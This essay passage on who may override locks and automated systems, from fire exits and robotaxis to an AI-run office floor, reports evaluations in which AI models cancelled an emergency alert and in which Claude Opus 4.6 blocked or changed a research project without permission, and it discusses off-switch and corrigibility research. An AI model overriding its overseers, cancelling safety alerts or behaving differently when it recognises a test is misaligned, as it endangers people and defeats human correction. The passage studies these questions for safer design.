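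Newer models differ widely. *From 8B to Frontier*, a blog post on a later set of tests, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cancelled the alert in at most 1% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 86% and DeepSeek V3.2 in all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell from 91% to between 10% and 13% with added safety instructions. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, which reran Anthropic's three scenarios on a smaller scale, found no harmful behaviour from Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. Tenants would rarely know which of these models their building's contractor had installed.

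The low rates are encouraging but hard to interpret, because Anthropic's scenarios are now public and models may recognise them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified a related scenario as a test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no harmful acts in 48 runs of two other Anthropic scenarios, and concludes that a real test needs harder and less public ones. Training can also improve a test score more than it improves behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues report that training on similar dilemmas brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than later models with broader ethical training.

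An AI agent can override people without a selfish motive. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated research project that an AI agent had objected to on ethical grounds. In 13 of 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission, then told the team. The researchers had searched for situations that would provoke such behaviour, so the rate is weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use. Still, an agent running a building might similarly hold a door shut because it judged the stairs unsafe.

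An agent that can report an emergency but cannot cancel the alert cannot repeat the server-room result, whatever its motives. With that limit in place, the building's owner does not have to decide which models are trustworthy.

### A specification for one office floor

The following specification is for an imaginary floor with 80 workers. The floor has a magnetic lock on the door to the stairs, a server room with a gas system, and a kitchen with a walk-in freezer. An AI agent runs it from day to day.

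| System | The AI may adjust | The AI may only advise on | The AI cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and cooling | Temperatures from 20 to 25°C | Settings outside that range | The range itself and the dials in each room |
| Fresh air | Flow above a fixed minimum | Closing off an area because of fumes | The minimum flow and the fire panel's fan controls |
| Lighting | Brightness in work areas | Repairs | Emergency lighting |
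| Doors | Entry for visitors a worker has approved | Suspending someone's badge | The exit button and the fire release |
| Fire alarm | Nothing | Where people are and whether cameras show smoke | Detectors, panel and sirens |
| Server-room gas | Nothing | Getting people out of the room | Discharge, countdown, abort switch and lockout valve |
| Freezer | Temperature within a food-safe range | Repairs | Inside release, light and alarm button |
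| Emergency calls | Placing a call | Extra information for the dispatcher | Cancelling or delaying a call |

The limits belong in the ordinary controllers and the wiring, not just in the AI's prompt. If the agent sends a command for 40°C, the heating controller ignores it. If the controller receives no valid command for 15 minutes, it returns to a fixed schedule. The fire panel sends the agent a copy of each alarm over a one-way link.

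Workers can turn the dial in their room, and the agent cannot undo the change for two hours. A switch at reception disconnects the agent from the whole floor. Anyone may press it, because a mistaken press only returns the floor to ordinary automation and might waste some energy. A second switch stops the fans, in case someone smells fumes coming through the vents. The fire panel can override this second switch, because clearing smoke may require the fans.

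The hardest choice is whether to let the agent stop a gas discharge in the server room. Forbidding it seems wrong if a camera shows a technician lying on the floor. But an agent with that power could also stop the discharge by mistake and let a fire grow, and a camera can miss someone behind a cabinet. Closing the lockout valve protects people during planned work. For quick visits, such as fetching a cable, the better remedy is a gas that is safe to breathe at the concentration the system uses, so that nobody's life depends on the camera.

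Under this arrangement, false alarms interrupt work. If burnt toast sets off the alarm four times a year and each evacuation takes 80 people away from work for 20 minutes, the floor loses about 107 hours of work a year. The agent may detect from the kitchen camera that there is no fire. It can tell the staff in charge, who may be able to bring everyone back sooner, but the stair door will already have opened.

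The owner should test the floor twice a year during working hours. In the first test, staff switch the agent off and check that the heating, air, lights and doors still work. In the second, the agent is running and sends commands to keep every door locked. A technician then sets off a smoke detector, and the stair door has to open by the time the siren starts.

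## What the cases share, where they differ, and the argument for a guarantee

Workers on that imaginary office floor can open the stair door whatever the AI agent decides, while residents of many locked care units have to wait for staff to let them out. The table compares who can override the system in each of the nine cases, and what people have instead if they can't override it.

| Case | Who holds the override | Status | What it depends on | What replaces it when denied |
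|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire exits | Anyone inside | Guaranteed, sometimes after a delay | A mechanical latch, or a direct cut in the lock's power | A supervised desk, where European rules allow denied exit |
| Elevators | Rescue crews | Denied to passengers between floors | The car's distance from a landing | An emergency call and a rescue |
| Train doors | Passengers on some trains, only staff on others | Conditional or denied | The train having stopped | An alarm, announcements and staff |
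| Factory machines | Anyone who can reach the button | Guaranteed, but only to stop the machine | Ideally, a circuit separate from the control program | Brakes and sensors, on machines that travel |
| Child locks | The parent or driver | Denied in the back seat | Whoever set the lock | The outside handle, or climbing to the front |
| Electric car doors | The occupants | Conditional in some cars | Battery power, or finding a mechanical release | A broken window or a rescuer |
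| Robotaxis | Passengers for the door, the company for movement | Conditional for leaving and stopping, usually denied for driving away | The car having stopped, the driving software and the data link | Remote staff and the police |
| Care units | Staff | Denied to residents | A key or code and, in many units, the fire alarm | Supervision and, for some residents, legal review |
| Buildings run by software | Occupants for doors, operators for heating and air | Guaranteed for most doors, often conditional for the rest | Door hardware, or the control software | Manual controls, if the owner has fitted them |

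The guaranteed overrides act directly on whatever is holding the door shut or driving the machine. Many of the weaker overrides send a request to software or another person and may get no response.

Designers deny people an exit either because the exit is dangerous to everyone or because particular people can't use it safely. An elevator keeps its doors shut because anyone could fall into an open shaft. Dementia units and the back seats of family cars have locks to protect certain occupants, though most adults could use the same doors safely. These locks wrongly confine anyone else behind them, such as an adult passenger or a hospital visitor.

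People can also be denied exit in ordinary office buildings. For elevator lobbies with no direct access to an exit, the International Building Code used to require at least one door to open freely, often into a tenant's office. According to iDigHardware, the 2024 edition lets owners lock these doors for security if the building has sprinklers and a fire alarm and the lobby has smoke detection and a two-way communication system. The doors must unlock in a power cut or when a detector sets off the alarm, but not when someone pulls a manual fire alarm. Someone who steps out on the wrong floor at night, just before the elevator breaks down, may depend on whoever answers a call from the lobby's communication system.

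### When a release reduces harm

A release that always works will sometimes let people walk into danger. Whether it does more good than harm depends on five quantities, which apply when a system is keeping someone in because staying seems safer:

- **p** is the chance that leaving is right anyway.
- **a** is the chance that the occupant uses the release when leaving is right.
- **b** is the chance that the occupant uses it when leaving is wrong.
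- **H** is the harm of staying when leaving was right.
- **L** is the harm of leaving when staying was right.

Without a release, everyone stays, and the expected harm is p·H. With one, some people who should leave still fail to get out, which contributes p·(1 − a)·H. Others leave when they should have stayed, which adds (1 − p)·b·L. The release therefore lowers the expected harm if:

p·a·H > (1 − p)·b·L

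Suppose the system is right 98% of the time (p = 0.02), four in five occupants use the release when they should (a = 0.8), and one in 20 uses it when they should not (b = 0.05). The release then reduces harm if H is more than about 3.1 times L. A car door release would easily meet this condition if staying meant burning to death and leaving meant a small risk of a bruise, but not if staying meant missing a flight and leaving meant stepping onto a motorway.

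The result depends heavily on who the occupant is and how well the system is working. The following figures are illustrative, with a = 0.8 throughout:

| Occupant | b | How many times L must H exceed, normally (p = 0.02)? | During an outage (p = 0.2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | 0.05 | 3.1 | 0.25 |
| Confused occupant | 0.6 | 37 | 3 |
| Ordinary adult, after a warning and a short delay | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

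An outage raises p because a system that has lost its data may keep people where they are for reasons largely unrelated to their safety. Within hours, a lock that did more good than harm may start doing more harm than good, even though nobody has changed its settings. Frightened people may also misuse the release more often. But even if b rose to 0.2 for an ordinary adult during the outage, H would only have to exceed L.

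The delay in the last row can also lead to deaths, because people may not get out in time. If the delay cut a from 0.8 to 0.5, an immediate release would be better than a delayed one whenever H was more than about 6.5 times L. This fits the American rule that a fire detector or sprinkler cancels the delay. Canada's exit-door rule has a similar priority, since its purpose, according to the National Research Council (NRC), is to limit delays in opening exit doors in an emergency.

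Hiding a release to prevent misuse can backfire, because a bored passenger has the whole journey to find the lever but someone in a smoke-filled car may have only seconds. If hiding it cut b from 0.05 to 0.03 but a from 0.8 to 0.2, H would have to be about 7 times L instead of 3.1 times.

Good data on b are scarce. *Passengers self-detraining at North Pole Junction* describes a train stranded in west London in July 2019 with 500 to 600 people on board. About 30 of them opened doors and climbed down onto tracks that were still electrified and open to other trains. That is 5 or 6%, close to the 0.05 in the example. But conditions on board were getting worse, so some may have had good reason to leave.

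The formula assumes that a locked door keeps everyone in, but at Clapham Common about a fifth of the passengers got out even though the train doors stayed shut. Denying people a release therefore prevents fewer unwise exits than the formula predicts.

The hardest quantity to estimate is p. Philip Koopman's blog post *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022) lists reasons a passenger might need to override a driverless car, including claustrophobia, a threatening fellow passenger and a fire in the cabin. Someone might also need the car to drive through heavy smoke, against its programming, to escape a burning town. Koopman doubts that designers could weigh all such cases in advance. The system's estimate of p covers only the dangers its designers thought of, so the true figure is probably higher.

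### The Off-Switch Game

Researchers have studied a similar question about AI systems, which is whether a machine would let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a simple game between a person and a robot. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. The person knows, but cannot fully explain it. The robot has a plan and three options:

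1. Carry out the plan without giving the person a chance to stop it.
2. Propose the plan and wait, so that the person can allow it or press the off switch.
3. Switch itself off.

Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to the person and a 30% chance that it harms the person by 20 points. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average (7 minus 6), and switching off is worth 0. If the robot leaves the switch alone and waits, a person who always chooses correctly will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 7 points on average, 6 more than acting at once, because the person's choice supplies information the robot lacks.

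This result weakens when people make mistakes. If the person chose at random, waiting would be worth only half a point, and the robot would do better to act at once. The more confident the robot is in its plan, the fewer mistakes it takes to make acting at once the better choice. If it estimates a 95% chance that the plan is good, acting is worth 8.5 points, while waiting for a person who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 8.45.

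Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They add that this reasoning applies to people with a limited ability to judge the situation, but not to an adult with a physical disability.

Their model of human error assumes that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. This may be too optimistic for emergencies, when people are frightened and have little time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption and lets the chance of human error depend on whether the robot's plan is good or bad. If the plan is to keep a door shut, this approach gives the inequality above.

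In both versions of the game, the person knows whether the plan is good, whereas a real passenger may not have seen the cyclist. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side knows something the other does not. In one example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code was written for. New code crashes the old system, but old code merely fails on the new one. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks first, and 1.75 if it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. Even a perfectly rational user therefore does better with an assistant that sometimes acts without permission.

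This is a real argument against leaving every decision to the occupant. But Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without loss. For a car door, this supports warning the passenger about the cyclist and then letting the passenger decide. The car can announce "cyclist behind you" in a second, while a passenger may struggle to describe chest pain or a strange smell in a form the software can use. The proof requires complete communication, though, and when communication is limited, the best strategy can be to defer less to the person.

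*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found that a robot that correctly infers what an imperfect person wants can outperform one that follows every order. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, it obeys less often than it should. The paper recommends erring on the side of obedience for now. A door controller with traffic sensors but no smoke detector has a similar gap in its model.

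These results show when a well-intentioned machine would benefit from leaving people the switch. They are a poor reason to let the machine decide whether people keep it, because the machine would rely on its own estimates, which may be wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking a machine's values so that respect for human control comes before its task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this approach does not require the machine to be uncertain about what people want. A mechanical door handle gives the occupant similar priority without relying on the machine's values.

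*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on the situation. This resembles a conditional override, where much depends on who decides whether the condition is met. Passengers can usually see for themselves whether a train has stopped, but they have no guarantee if the condition is that the AI considers their request sensible.

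### What the sum leaves out

The formula treats each occasion separately, but one fault can affect many people at once. Suppose a remote operator frees 95% of the people who need to leave on ordinary days, but only 5% during outages. If half of the people who need to leave are caught in outages, the operator frees only 50% overall. A mechanical release that 80% of people can use does better, though it would score lower in a test on an ordinary day.

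A release can also fail for the same reason that people need it. Suppose the power has failed in nine out of ten cases where someone needs to escape from a car. An electronic button that 80% of people can use when the power is on would free only 8% of those who need it. It would still work for a child playing with it on an ordinary day, so it would carry most of the risk of a release and provide little of the benefit.

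The formula also assumes that whoever controls the lock wants the occupant to be safe. The Triangle factory's owners were worried about stolen cloth, and the Boston driver's passenger had good reason to fear him. If 1% of locked doors were locked by someone hostile, p would rise from 0.02 to about 0.03. H would then have to exceed L by a factor of about 2 instead of 3.1, and the harm of staying would probably be much worse. A handle protects the passenger even if nobody has identified the driver as hostile.

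Well-meaning people can also use this power unfairly. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites evidence that people often misjudge when to override an algorithm. In Kentucky, judges using a tool to assess defendants before trial were more likely to override a low-risk score if the defendant was Black. Staff who decide which residents may go outside could show similar bias, and the residents affected would have no way to open the door themselves.

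Even perfect figures would not be enough to decide whether a system may keep someone inside. Most people would be safer at home on an icy morning, so if a wasted day does less harm than a broken hip, the formula could support locking healthy adults in their houses until the ice melts. Few people would accept this, because adults are generally entitled to take such risks with their own bodies.

John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, Mill thought others could pull them back, since the person does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, he thought others should warn the person and then let them cross. He made an exception for children and people who are delirious or otherwise unable to think clearly.

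Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which protects people from choices they have not understood or freely made, from hard paternalism, which overrides an informed choice. If a car delays opening its door while it warns a passenger about a cyclist, that is soft paternalism. It becomes hard paternalism if the door stays shut after the passenger has heard the warning and still wants to get out.

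A defender of the lock could reply that many people would agree to it in advance. Someone in the early stages of dementia, for instance, might prefer a locked home to the risk of freezing outside. This is a good reason to respect that person's decision, but a weaker reason to lock in a neighbour who never agreed.

The argument from liberty is also weaker when leaving endangers other people. A passenger who opens a car door may choose to risk their own injury, but a cyclist who hits the door did not choose that risk. Conditions on leaving that protect others, such as waiting for a train to stop, are therefore easier to justify than those that protect only the person leaving.

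### Children, dementia and other objections

Small children are the clearest exception to a guarantee that everyone can use. A toddler can pull a handle without understanding traffic, so b may be as high for a toddler as for a confused adult. But an adult with the child can hold the override instead, and the child's release can start working again if that adult leaves.

Age is only a rough guide to who needs this protection. Koopman thinks an 8-year-old should probably not be able to leave a school vehicle in the middle of a highway to avoid going to school. A 14-year-old, however, might be mature enough to get a younger sibling out of a car filling with smoke. Software may also misjudge someone's age. The California Public Utilities Commission says Waymo has described procedures for detecting unaccompanied minors in its cars. Such detection is a good way to alert staff, but if it also disabled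 the door, it could trap a short adult.

For residents with dementia, b can stay high for years, and a warning may not help. Delayed egress was once the most restrictive lock that American healthcare buildings could use. Locksmith Ledger explains that a resident in memory care could set off the alarm repeatedly and might get out alone if staff didn't reach the door in time. In 2009, the model codes gained rules for controlled egress in response.

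This is the strongest of the five cases for denying the exit, since H would normally have to be 37 times L. But that figure applies to a confused resident, not to everyone who lives or works in the unit. If p rises to 0.9 in a fire, opening the lock reduces harm even for the confused resident, unless leaving is about 12 times as harmful as staying. The lock should therefore open when the fire alarm goes off.

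Suicide risk is different because a patient may want to leave in order to die. A warning about the danger will not deter such a patient, and L may be death. But the harm that matters is the extra deaths an open door would cause, not all suicides among patients who leave. The German comparison of open and locked hospitals left the effect of open doors on suicides too uncertain to justify locking in every patient. A temporary restriction on one patient, imposed after a clinician's assessment and promptly reviewed, is easier to defend.

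Traffic is a good reason to keep a car door from opening until the car has stopped. In June 2026, a passenger in San Francisco took off their seat belt and opened a rear door while a Waymo was moving. A crash report to NHTSA (2026) gives the speed as 6 mph and records a collision involving the passenger, although the car had detected the open door and begun to slow down. But a door that opens only after the car stops is useful only if the passenger also has a reliable way to stop the car.

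People will also use releases by accident or as a joke. A ten-minute delay for 500 train passengers wastes about 83 hours of their time in total. Designers can often reduce this misuse without keeping anyone in. The three-second push on American delayed-egress doors, for example, filters out accidental bumps. Alarmed covers and fines for deliberate misuse discourage pranks but still let someone in danger get out.

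A railway or robotaxi company might prefer to have a remote operator check each request first, but requests can pile up when many cars need help at once, as in San Francisco's power cut. Koopman adds that screening will be hard on New Year's Eve, when many passengers may be drunk. A passenger with a real emergency could then be stuck behind prank requests.
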